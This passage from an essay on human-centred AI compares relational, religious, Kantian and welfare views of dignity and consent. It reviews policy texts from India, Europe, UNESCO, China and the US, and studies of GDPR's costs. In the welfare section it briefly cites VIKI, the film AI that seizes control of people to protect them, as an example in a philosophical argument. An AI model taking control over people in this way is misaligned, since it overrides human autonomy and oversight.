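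Confucians attach duties to roles such as parent, minister and friend. A Confucian critic might therefore ask who at the bank owed the applicant a lender's duties. If the software decided and no employee was responsible for her, the bank has taken on a lender's power without the duties.

### When everyone has agreed

Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) argues that writers on AI often praise Ubuntu for its care and solidarity without showing how it would change a decision. The paper finds more substance in what relational thinkers say about consent.

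Some of their arguments concern defective consent. Ugar notes that people agree to terms too long and legalistic to understand, and that humanitarian organizations pass records to third parties without going back to ask permission. Anonymizing the records hides people's names but does not stop anyone from trading the data. A Kantian or a defender of free choice can accept most of this and ask for shorter forms and fresh permission.

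The relational and free-choice views disagree about some arrangements to which everyone has given informed, voluntary consent. Suppose a car insurer offers every driver in a city a discount for sharing location data, and every driver understands the offer and accepts. The insurer then uses the data to charge each driver according to their own habits instead of spreading risk across the city. Nurses who drive home at three in the morning now pay twice what they did. Every driver agreed to share their data, but together they have ended an arrangement in which they carried one another's risks. On a relational view, that loss is objectionable in itself because it weakens solidarity, while on the free-choice view there is nothing to object to.

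Other moral views can support the relational objection. A utilitarian would object if the nurses lost more than other drivers gained, and Fahmy's version of Kant's rule also recognizes duties that permission doesn't cancel. The real disagreement is with people who think valid consent settles the matter. They can reply that careful drivers had been paying for careless ones for years without being asked, and that "solidarity" is a flattering name for this. That reply is reasonable for careless drivers, but not for nurses, who have little choice about when they drive home.

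Relational thinkers also emphasize that data about one person is usually data about others. The man whose posts the company copied wrote a long thread about his father's illness. Even if he had agreed to the training, his father hadn't, and if the illness runs in the family, the thread also reveals something about his sisters. The company might be able to ask one family for consent, but asking everyone affected becomes impractical when it learns from a million people's records how to make predictions about everybody else. Afrika Techno Policy therefore recommends collective oversight instead of individual consent.

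### Data as a shared good

Some authors who draw on Ubuntu propose a data commons, a resource that the people connected with it govern together and that nobody may treat as a commodity. *The Dignity-Centric Stack* bases a similar proposal on the work of Emmanuel Mounier, a twentieth-century French philosopher whose "personalism" distinguished the individual, an isolated holder of rights, from the person, who exists in a community. Mounier thought that markets and centralized states both turn persons into individuals. He wanted smaller institutions to stand between people and the state, and *The Dignity-Centric Stack* gives the commons that role. Companies and governments could pay for the commons and use it, but paying would not give them votes.

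Its author admits that this stops only one form of capture. If the commons can't replace a supplier of computer chips, that supplier could get its way by threatening to leave, whatever the voting rules.

Collective control may also protect the man who wrote the posts less than an individual right to consent would, though it protects his sisters better. Under Kleingeld's test, the company must leave his posts out if he says no. Leo's principle that affected people should share in decisions gives him a say but not a veto, so a commons might hear his objection and still decide to train a model for cancer patients on his thread.

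Defenders of the commons would answer that an individual's veto never gave them much power. One person who refuses a platform's terms loses access to the platform, while a million people who bargain together might change the terms. Mhlambi takes a similar approach to whole communities. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, says a statement he helped draft calls for marginalized groups to "decide and build their own dignified socio-technical futures". A commons still needs an explicit rule about whether individual members can refuse a group decision.

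### Religious reasons in a plural society

A data protection law applies to Catholics, Hindus and atheists, and most of the people it binds don't accept the pope's authority. The American philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should be able to justify their most basic laws to one another with reasons that don't depend on a particular faith. By that standard, the belief that God gave everyone infinite dignity can't by itself justify a ban on automated refusals. Rawls still allowed believers to argue from their faith in public, as long as they could also offer reasons that others share in due course.

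Leo's main conclusions can meet that condition. An atheist can support a right of appeal because software makes mistakes, or because people hate having nobody to talk to. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in the discussions around the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, described people with violently opposed beliefs who agreed on a list of rights as long as nobody asked them why.

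Believers also reply that secular starting points aren't neutral. Tiribelli (2026), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics and Governance*, argues that AI ethics supposedly "for people" mostly rests on Western ideas of personhood and therefore misses harms to Indigenous peoples. If every account of the person reflects a particular tradition, it seems arbitrary to exclude only the religious ones. This is a good argument for including popes and elders in the debate, but it doesn't give an atheist a reason to obey a rule that only a Catholic has grounds to accept. At the launch of the encyclical, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a reason to listen to religious critics that doesn't depend on faith. He said that developers are influenced by ambition, competition and financial pressure, so they need critics whom those incentives can't sway.

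Maritain's kind of agreement can break down once officials have to interpret the rule. Suppose the bank lets refused applicants appeal to a second, more accurate program. That may be enough if the purpose of an appeal is to correct mistakes, but not if it is for another human being to hear the applicant, as Czerny's account of people as made for relationship suggests. A legislator who wants to require a human hearing would have to defend that requirement in terms the atheist can share, perhaps by arguing that a person who has lost her home is owed somebody's attention.

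### What happens to people who dissent

Suppose a village cooperative manages its members' medical records as a commons, and nearly everyone wants to let a company train a diagnostic model on the records. One woman, who has HIV and hasn't told her family, refuses.

Some versions of relational ethics would make her position worse. According to a paper for the Africa Knows conference, Ubuntu favours transparency towards members of the group over individual privacy, which would make her secrecy look like a fault. Ugar describes a criticism of Metz by the philosopher Polycarp Ikuenobe, who holds that dignity is partly earned through conduct that promotes harmonious living. If Ikuenobe is right, a woman who keeps obstructing her neighbours could lose some of the dignity that is supposed to protect her. A government could also cite his view to defend software that scores citizens on their contribution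 to the community. Ikuenobe is not an isolated case, since Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, finds that nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics include a dignity based on a normative idea of personhood.

Feminist scholars add that somebody has to decide what counts as harmony. Mensah and van Wynsberghe, whose work Afrika Techno Policy discusses, argue that patriarchal readings of Ubuntu can keep women marginalized. They want to revise Ubuntu rather than reject it, so that it accounts for who holds power in a community and who bears the burdens.

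Metz answers Ikuenobe most directly. If dignity depends on the capacity for relationship, the woman who refuses has as much of it as the village head. Ugar adds that Metz, unlike some other communitarians, doesn't put communal harmony above the individual in every case, because the community owes her a harmonious relationship too. *Ubuntu in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* likewise includes each individual's intrinsic value among Ubuntu's principles. Mhlambi emphasizes procedure. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), a research centre at Harvard, quotes an interview in which he accepted that seeking consensus will make building AI slow, and said the focus should be on the dignity of everyone affected. True consensus would protect the woman better than a majority vote because it requires her agreement, but it would also pressure her to explain herself to the whole village.

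Confucians can point to classics that praise people who speak up. In the *Analects*, Confucius says that a good person seeks harmony without sameness, and the *Classic of Filial Piety* requires a son to protest when his father is about to do wrong. These texts support an official who tells a ruler that his surveillance system is unjust, but they give less support to someone who has no criticism to offer and only wants to be left alone.

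Catholics can say that people never lose their dignity by dissenting, because nobody earned it. But that belief hasn't always protected dissenters. Pope Gregory XVI condemned liberty of conscience in 1832, and the Second Vatican Council declared a right to religious freedom only in 1965, basing it on the much older doctrine of the dignity of the person. Besides her neighbours' belief in her worth, the woman in the village likewise needs a rule that lets her keep her records out without giving a reason, even if everyone else has voted to put them in.

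## How governments and campaigners argue for human-centred AI

Governments and campaigners have written a lot about human-centred AI since about 2018, but most of it is compatible with the dignity view, the welfare view and the free-choice view. A minister may promise to protect people because they are ends in themselves, or because people who distrust AI won't use it, so the growth she has forecast won't arrive. A woman who wants to keep her medical records out of her village's common pool needs a written rule whichever account of dignity her neighbours accept.

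As with the two companies that asked writers for permission, her reason matters once protecting people gets expensive. It is therefore useful to ask what each of these documents allows governments and companies to sacrifice for other aims. We can't always tell, since few politicians rank their aims in public. Mentioning growth also proves little by itself, just as a doctor who says that honesty keeps her patients coming back has not admitted that she would lie if it didn't.

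### Modi's speech

In the official text on PMIndia, Modi follows his line about data points with the conclusion "Therefore, AI must be democratized." He meant inclusion and empowerment, above all in the Global South.

Modi's benchmark of "Welfare for all, Happiness for all" belongs to the welfare view. An old Buddhist formula refers to the welfare and happiness of the many, and his Sanskrit phrase replaces "many" with "all". A policy that makes most people happier and a few worse off could satisfy the old wording but might not satisfy the new one. However, "all" may only mean that everybody counts in the total, which a utilitarian would accept.

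The sentence about data points is about dignity, but the conclusion is about distribution, and the first doesn't imply the second. A company could give every farmer in India a free AI assistant and still record everything they ask it. The argument needs a further premise, perhaps that people become raw material when they supply the data and somebody else owns the tools. Ugar's complaint about colonial extraction comes close to that premise, which also fits Modi's calls elsewhere in the speech for open code and for AI as a "Global Common Good". If ownership is the problem, sharing it is at least part of the remedy. But sharing ownership does nothing for the woman whose loan the bank refused, because she would still have nobody at the bank to talk to, even with an excellent chatbot on her phone.

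Modi gave a good example of democratization in his article after the summit, *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI* (2026). The Indian dairy cooperative Amul runs an assistant called Sarlaben, which advises 3.6 million dairy farmers, mostly women, about their cattle in their own language. A farmer with a sick buffalo gains a lot from this advice. Whether she is treated as more than a data point depends on things Modi left out, such as whether she can stop a lender from seeing her herd's records.

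The speech also compares AI to satellite navigation, which suggests a route and leaves the final decision to us. The comparison describes a driver's autonomy well, but when a bank uses software to score loan applications, the bank is in the driver's position. Its managers can overrule the software, so people remain in command, but the applicant has no such power.

Modi summed up his policy in the acronym MANAV, which means "human". The letters stand for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. Oddly, he explained national sovereignty with the sentence "Data belongs to those who generate it". "Those who generate it" could mean the person typing, the company whose app records the typing, or the country where both are. In the article, Modi explained the same letter as "Respect for national rights over data",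 which doesn't mention the people who generate the data.

The two versions lead to the same conclusion when a foreign company takes Indians' records, since a strong state can protect its citizens' data better than each citizen could alone. They conflict when an Indian ministry wants records that a citizen would rather keep private, because a personal right over data would count against the ministry and a national right would count in its favour. The article may just be a shortened version of the speech, but the shortening turned the line that best supported individual control into a claim of state power.

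If his words are taken literally, the ban on reducing people to data points is the only thing Modi refused to compromise on. He did not say what should happen if including everyone required using the records of people who object. He evidently treated jobs as negotiable, since he predicted that more people would find "higher-value, creative, and meaningful roles" and called for lifelong learning, but did not promise that anyone would keep their current job. Trust also has a practical purpose, since the article describes it as the foundation of AI's future.

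### Guidelines, law and treaty in Europe

In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group wrote that respecting dignity means treating people as moral subjects and not "merely as objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated". As in Modi's speech, the word "merely" allows for ordinary sorting, such as a university's use of exam results.

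The experts accepted that ethical principles conflict and that developers have to balance them, but they held that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. Few official documents state the dignity view so plainly. The experts also warned that people might not take up AI they couldn't trust, and so might miss its economic benefits. On paper, they gave dignity priority over this economic reason for protecting people.

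It is less clear what the absolute rule forbids, and such a rule is easier to support if nobody has to name a product that it rules out. The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group, had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that members from industry, among others, insisted on removing the phrase. The published guidelines list "critical concerns" instead.

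The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding. Its purpose, under Article 1, is to improve the EU's internal market and "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. On a quick reading, uptake is the goal and people's rights are a condition on reaching it. A "high level" of protection also sounds like a matter of degree, which dignity is not on Kant's account.

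That reading is probably too harsh. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it power, and they give it much broader power to regulate the single market than to protect dignity as such. Its lawyers would have had to write market language into Article 1 even if every legislator had regarded dignity as an end in itself. A condition on reaching a goal is also what philosophers mean by a constraint. The fundamental rights in Article 1 are those of the EU's Charter, which opens by declaring human dignity "inviolable", and the Charter's official explanations add that dignity must be respected even where the law restricts a right. The Act bans a few practices outright but permits the scoring of loan applicants under certain conditions, so legislators evidently did not think that scoring people always treats them merely as objects.

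The third European text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. Article 7 of the convention obliges states to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" throughout the life of an AI system, and does not mention uptake or growth. In the explanatory report, the drafters warned against reducing people to "mere data points", nearly two years before Modi used the same words in New Delhi.

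The treaty's article on scope allows exceptions to its protections. States need not apply the convention when they use AI to protect their national security, although other human rights law still binds them, and national defence is excluded altogether. For private companies, states may either apply the convention's duties or take other measures. So a secret service that profiles travellers may fall outside the article on dignity, and a bank may face different rules in different countries. The convention binds only those that ratify it, and it could take effect only after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. The United States signed on the first day, under President Joe Biden, but signing alone doesn't oblige a country to apply the treaty.

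European officials give both kinds of reason so often that they hardly seem to notice the difference. The cover of an issue of ECA Journal (2026), the magazine of the EU's auditors, quotes the commissioner Henna Virkkunen, "I want this continent to become an AI Continent", and another interviewee's view that for democracies "legitimacy comes from protecting the rights of their citizens". The second remark presents rights as a source of legitimacy, which is useful to a government, although it sounds like the dignity view. Members of national ethics councils came a little closer to ranking the aims when they met in Copenhagen in November 2025. The National Ethics Councils Forum's *Statement on Ethical Responsibility towards a Value-Based European Digital Sovereignty* (2025) rejects guiding digital technology by "efficiency or market forces alone". The word "alone" still allows efficiency some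 weight, and the sentence doesn't specify how much.

### UNESCO, China and the United States

In November 2021 the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It is not binding, but it is stricter than many binding rules. It states that "no human being" should be harmed or subordinated at any stage of an AI system's life, that people "should never be objectified", and that no one should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The phrase "no human being" protects each person separately, so a benefit to a million others does not justify harming one person.

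China was one of the states that adopted it. Two years later the Chinese government published its own *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which calls for a "people-centered approach". Its goal is the wellbeing of humanity, on condition that developers ensure the security of society and respect "the rights and interests of humanity". The language is close to UNESCO's, but it refers to humanity where UNESCO refers to the human being. Humanity can benefit from something that harms one person, so an official could follow the Chinese text faithfully and still decide that public order justifies violating a dissident's privacy. The initiative also calls on countries to respect one another's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad, which resembles the third letter of MANAV.

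In an executive order of January 2025, President Donald Trump made it US policy to maintain the country's dominance in AI in order to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Human flourishing is a real goal of the order, which lists it first, but it is a welfare goal, something for the country to produce more of. The policy statement does not limit what the government or a company may do to a person while pursuing that goal.

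On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as opening an era of "Super Intelligence". On the same day Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies joined voluntarily, and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised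 the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A company can drop a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, so nearly everything in the accord can be traded away. The accord may still reflect concern for people. A defender of free choice could argue that a government respects its citizens by letting them decide which AI products to buy or avoid. That argument is stronger for someone who buys a chatbot than for someone who bought nothing but whose posts were used to train it.

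### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 an American coalition published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. By early December 2026 more than 900 individuals and 313 organizations had signed. The declaration makes specific demands. In *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, an announcement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research organization, Hardin (2026) counts 33 principles, including a ban on legal personhood for AI and criminal liability for some executives.

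The declaration's firmest language is about control. Under the heading "Human Control Is Non-Negotiable", a clause leaves humans to choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The bank's managers are humans, and they chose to delegate. If the clause protects only whoever does the delegating, it does nothing for the refused applicant. Another clause calls for AI that will "empower, rather than enfeeble" its users, but it doesn't cover her either, because she isn't a user.

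The clause on data would help her more, because it would give people the right to see, correct and delete personal data in "active systems, AI training sets, and derived inferences". A credit score is an inference, so she could find out what the bank had concluded about her and challenge any mistake. But she couldn't correct an accurate record of missed payments, and the clause doesn't give her a hearing to explain them.

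The writer could ask the company to delete his posts, which is much more than most people can do now. But he would first have to find out that they had been copied, because the clause doesn't require anyone to ask him beforehand. Deleting the posts from the training set also would not by itself change a model already trained on them. The signatories would therefore let the company start without his permission, and in Kleingeld's terms its use would not depend on his consent until he objected.

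The signatories also call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would last until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. These conditions guard against danger and against imposing a huge change on people who don't want it. They don't imply that superintelligence would be an affront to dignity even if it were safe and popular, although some of the coalition's religious members may believe it would be.

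The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, supported the declaration's principles but added its own statement, which called work "an essential element of human dignity" and opposed the displacement of workers. Kant, by contrast, counted a worker's skill among the things that have a price. The declaration's main text has a clause on sharing prosperity broadly, which a government might satisfy by paying a translator who lost her job. If the unions are right, even generous compensation would not fully make up for that loss.

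Supporters also point to the declaration's popularity. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports a February 2026 web survey in which 1,004 likely US voters chose between opposing statements. Of these, 80% preferred putting humans in charge, with strong oversight, and 10% preferred fast and lightly regulated AI. The institute supports the declaration and paid for a campaign on the same theme. Few people will choose "lightly regulated" over "humans in charge" when neither option mentions a drawback. Asking Americans how much they would pay for control, or how long they would wait for a new drug to keep it, would better show whether they regard it as non-negotiable.

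### Whose agency, and whose control

On 16 November 2026 two bodies that advise the European Commission, one on science and the other on ethics, published a joint statement on AI. The abstract of the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* puts safety and security first, as "absolute prerequisites" for developing and deploying AI. The advisers say low-risk uses may go ahead faster, while uses that are risky, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing and human oversight. They want Europe to avoid weakening its existing laws and to rely less on foreign companies to judge how safe AI is. They promise to enable innovation while "always safeguarding security, fundamental rights, democratic accountability and human agency".

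This is a strong text by the test of trade-offs, because "always" allows no exception for profit. However, the advisers also want the safeguards to be "proportionate", which means weighing their burden against the risk. The two words are compatible if the advisers mean that agency is always protected but the means may vary, but they would conflict if an official decided that a small loss of agency was proportionate to a large gain in speed.

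Humana (2026), a small American nonprofit, asked in *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* whose agency the statement would protect. It imagines a clerk in a housing office who oversees software that ranks applicants. She may move any name on the list, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds each. An inspector could report that a human being supervises the system, even though the clerk can't see how the software produced the ranking and the applicants can't speak to her. A law could therefore protect the agency of the official who bought the software, or even that of the clerk, without protecting that of the applicants.

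"Human control" has the same ambiguity on a larger scale. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) explains that Burnham was worried about AI that improves itself with little or no human direction. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards. The first is that "AI does what we want". He also said that elected governments should shape AI's future.

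The "we" in this argument is humanity, or the voters of a democracy. A ministry that used software to refuse disability benefits without appeal would fully meet the first safeguard if ministers wanted them refused. This is not a criticism of Burnham's aim, since no individual's autonomy would be worth much if nobody could control AI. Collective control may therefore be necessary for everything the dignity view requires, but it isn't sufficient, because a government that has secured it may still treat particular people merely as means.

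### A virtue every government can claim

Indian, Chinese and European authorities now support "human-centred" AI or a variant of the term, and a campaign that includes both Bannon and Rice has adopted "pro-human". Critics reply that voters can't learn much from a description that fits all of them. Modi contrasted human-centric AI with "machine-centric" AI, which no government campaigns for. The campaign's declaration mentions an "influential fringe" that wants to replace humanity, but this fringe does not hold office anywhere.

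ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, accused the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 of "paying lip service to human rights" while leaders announced investments, including €109 billion of private money in France (*In the rush to embrace AI, do not sacrifice human rights*, 2025). It described the summit's language on rights as weak and generic, and objected that the discussion mostly concerned private companies, although some of the gravest risks come from governments' use of AI in policing, migration control and welfare.

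Governments' language about AI is also a poor guide to their laws. American lenders have had to give refused applicants specific reasons since the 1970s, long before anyone in Washington talked about AI and human flourishing. China's 2021 data protection law lets people reject certain important decisions made by software alone, although the country's *Global AI Governance Initiative* refers only to humanity. How well officials enforce either right is a separate question.

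Campaigners add to the confusion when they defend rights by saying they promote growth. ARTICLE 19 itself argues that human rights will produce more "widely-accepted technologies" and save companies and governments from expensive lawsuits. This is sensible advocacy, since the ministers it has to persuade want growth, but the argument works only while the public is reluctant to adopt AI. If people adopt AI enthusiastically without human rights protections, a minister who accepted the argument no longer has a reason to provide them.

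The best reply to the critics is that insincere words can still be useful to other people. In 1975 the Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act, a legally non-binding agreement with Western countries. They wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders, and accepted a passage on human rights to get it. Within two years dissidents in Moscow had formed a group to monitor whether the government kept its word, and in Czechoslovakia Charter 77 quoted the government's own commitments back to it. The authorities imprisoned many of the dissidents, and historians still disagree about how much the agreement weakened communist rule. Even so, the authorities could no longer dismiss the dissidents' demands as something they had never accepted.

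In that agreement the governments traced human rights to "the inherent dignity of the human person", but they also listed freedoms of thought, conscience and religion. It is much easier to show that a government has jailed someone for a pamphlet than that it has failed to respect dignity in general. Some of the language on AI is similarly specific. Anyone can check whether a state runs a social scoring system, which UNESCO's members said should not happen, or whether a company deletes a person's data from its training sets on request. Dorothea Winter, an ethicist who spoke for the humanist movement at a European Commission seminar in June 2026, also made concrete requests. She wanted a publicly owned AI trust and a stronger right to human review of AI decisions, according to Humanists International's *Humanists warn EU of AI monopolies, urge public ownership and human control* (2026).

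Prime Minister Modi's words would be harder to use. If an Indian citizen wanted her records back from a ministry and quoted his statement that data belongs to those who generate it, the ministry could quote his article, published four days later, on national rights over data. She would then have to rely on India's data protection law.

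## The case for judging AI policy by welfare

A data protection law that lets a citizen have her records deleted burdens other people. A ministry has to pay staff to find and delete the records, and a hospital may lose data it was using to study a disease. On the welfare view, she should have this right only if people's lives go better overall in a country that grants it.

### Promoting autonomy instead of honouring it

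People who agree that something is valuable can still disagree about how to respond to it. Mulgan, in *Utilitarianism*, lists several responses, including honouring a value, which means respecting and trying to protect each instance of it. Consequentialists, who judge acts and policies by their results, think we should promote what is valuable by bringing about as much of it as we can. Utilitarians are consequentialists who want to promote well-being. In lending, for example, a defender of the dignity view honours each applicant's autonomy, while a consequentialist who cares about autonomy asks which policy leaves the most people able to carry out their plans.

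Utilitarians who follow Mill in counting autonomy as part of well-being usually want to leave people a lot of freedom, which helps them answer the common criticism that their theory would justify controlling people for their own good. In *Digital Humanism*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld conclude that utilitarian ethics supports the actions of VIKI, the computer in the film *I, Robot* that takes control of people in order to protect them. A follower of Mill would say that VIKI miscalculated, because people under permanent guard lose their autonomy and, with it, much of their well-being. A critic can answer that nobody's freedom should depend on such a calculation.

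Utilitarians also ask who is harmed by a constraint. A patient who dies because a privacy rule prevented the trial of a drug she needed had as much dignity as the people whose records stayed private. People who argue for constraints tend to describe the person protected in detail and leave out those who are made worse off. A constraint that makes most people worse off therefore needs a justification, and utilitarians think few such constraints have one that those people would accept.

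### Ten thousand loan applications

Suppose 10,000 people apply to the bank for loans. At the error rates imagined earlier, loan officers would refuse 600 people who would have repaid, and the software would refuse 400 such people. Each of these refusals costs the applicant €1,000, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate or give up her plan. Deciding an application costs €20 with an officer and €1 with the software. All the figures in this example are invented.

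The bank could also let the software decide but offer refused applicants a hearing with an employee who can change the decision. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a hearing, each hearing costs €60, and the employees reverse 100 of the wrongful refusals. Bad loans are equally common under all three policies.

| Policy | Wrongful refusals | Cost to those applicants | Cost of deciding | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
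| Loan officers | 600 | €600,000 | €200,000 | €800,000 |
| Software alone | 400 | €400,000 | €10,000 | €410,000 |
| Software with hearings | 300 | €300,000 | €70,000 | €370,000 |

On the welfare view, the bank should use software with hearings. On the dignity view, if the bank owes refused applicants a hearing, it must not use software alone, whatever the totals are. It may use software with hearings or keep its loan officers, provided they listen. On the free-choice view, the bank may decide for itself. Hearings cost it €60,000 and win back 100 good customers, so it has a financial reason to offer them only if it earns more than €600 from each customer.

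If hearings reverse fewer than 60 refusals, they cost more than they save, so on the welfare view they should be dropped. If they reverse only 40, dropping them saves €20,000. But people may also value being heard even when the answer is still no. If each of the 1,000 applicants who asked for a hearing valued it at more than €20, that would justify keeping the hearings. If hearings never changed a decision, each applicant would have to value theirs at more than €60.

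The answer also depends on how much harm a refusal does. Suppose 300 of the software's 400 wrongful refusals affect people who missed payments while in hospital, and some of them lose their homes as a result. Software alone is then worse than loan officers if those 300 refusals cost more than €2,300 each on average.

The economist John Harsanyi suggested a way to defend such totals to the people who lose. He asked which arrangement someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anybody in it. An applicant in that position has a 6% chance of a wrongful refusal from the loan officers and a 4% chance from the software, so she would choose the software. This is a good reply to the charge that the bank sacrifices some applicants for others, but it is less persuasive to a woman just out of hospital, who already knows that her risk from the software is higher than 4%.

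Whether real software makes fewer mistakes than real loan officers is a separate question, and the answer varies from one task to another.

### What the GDPR cost

The best evidence on the downsides of protective rules comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It requires organizations to have a legal ground for using personal data and gives people the right to see, correct and delete their data. Most studies of its effects cover the years before chatbots became popular.

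Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47.2%. The fall in new releases mattered more for their estimate of long-run harm. Developers can't easily tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a law that nearly halves the number of attempts also prevents many successes. The researchers simulated an app store with 47.2% of its apps removed at random and found that the value users got from apps, beyond what they paid, fell by 32%. When they assumed that developers could partly predict success, the loss was 17.5%.

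Janßen and colleagues put the larger loss at $28.74 per user per year. Apps also asked for slightly less private data after the law, and earlier research on the harm such requests do to people suggested that this was worth between $1.13 and $11.25 per user. On these figures the law did users more harm than good, even at the lower estimate, which puts the loss at about $16. However, the researchers had no reliable way to estimate how users respond to prices, so they trusted their percentages more than their dollar amounts.

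They also had no group of apps exempt from the law, because it applies to any developer with users in the EU. In a response published by the University of Oxford (2022), researchers pointed out that Apple's store saw no similar drop, and that Google had announced in December 2017 that it would remove outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared from Google's store in one day, over a month before the law took effect. The researchers concluded that nobody could separate the law's effect from Google's clean-up without data that only Google had.

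The law probably did remove some apps. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of about 650 German developers, 6.5% said the law had led them to delete at least one app completely, and 8.6% had decided not to launch one. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether. But if the law caused only half of the fall in new apps, the loss per user might be about $8 on the lower estimate, which is within the range of the gain. The study therefore doesn't show whether app users gained or lost overall.

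Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, made a better comparison, using records from a large cloud-computing company to compare EU firms with similar American firms in the same industries. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms were storing 26% less data and doing 15% less computing than the American firms, after adjusting for earlier differences between the two groups. Demirer and colleagues calculated that the law had raised the cost of data by 22%. But data is a small part of what most firms spend, so total production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%, depending on the industry. Across the industries they studied, the increase came to €18.1 billion a year, or about €40 for each person in the EU. Their estimate leaves out any effects on innovation and any benefits of privacy.

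Medical research provides a more troubling example, because the people who lose may be seriously ill. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines* describes a study by Sukhun Kang and Jennifer Kao, which found that the drug companies most exposed to the law ran about 18% fewer Phase II trials after 2018. These trials are the first to test whether a drug works in patients. Kang and Kao measured exposure by how much each company had relied on trial sites in the EU, according to the abstract in the programme for the American Economic Association's *The Economics of Pharmaceutical and Medical Innovation* (2026). Patients may have lost less than the 18% suggests, because less exposed companies may have run some of the missing trials, and most drugs that enter Phase II never reach the market.

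*Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) estimated that strict privacy laws had cut research spending by the world's largest research spenders in drugs and biotechnology by about 39% after four years. That is surprisingly large next to a rise of less than 1% in production costs, and the data include the pandemic, when drug research was far from normal. Still, both studies found effects in the same direction, and even a much smaller effect would matter to people waiting for a treatment.

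Other protections may be cheap. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) estimates that a firm would lose 23 cents per person by replacing an opaque model for choosing which customers to target with a short rule that people can understand. If explaining loan decisions cost the same, the bank could explain all 10,000 for $2,300, roughly the cost of two wrongful refusals in the example above. Lending is harder than marketing, so the true cost could be much higher, but a welfare calculation won't always favour fewer protections.

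### The business case for looser rules

Companies that want looser rules often complain about uncertainty as well as cost. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, a June 2026 article from the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), criticized EU governments' position on a data reform now under negotiation. The confederation wants clear, predictable rules that make Europe more competitive, and objected that companies would have to rely on non-binding guidance instead. Someone who holds the dignity view can agree with much of this, because a rule can be both strict and clear. A flat ban is often easier to follow than an instruction to balance a company's interests against a customer's.

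Business groups also say that strict rules slow innovation. Bay Area Council's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation* cites a finding that countries under the GDPR had 10.8% fewer AI patents than unaffected countries, after allowing for earlier differences. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* puts the fall in American-led deals at 20.63%. Some of this money went instead to start-ups outside Europe that were closer to the investors.

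Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, reach a different conclusion from 4.7 million European patent applications. They found no absolute fall in EU patenting after the GDPR or the AI Act. They attribute only about 2% of the gap between EU and US research spending, as a share of the economy, to strict regulation. In privacy technology, the EU fell behind the United States in the number of patents but did better on valuable inventions that firms had patented in several major markets. The two patent findings can both be true, since patenting can keep growing but more slowly than it would have without the law. Tomić and Dragičević acknowledge that EU and American trends in privacy patents may have differed before the GDPR, which weakens the privacy comparison.

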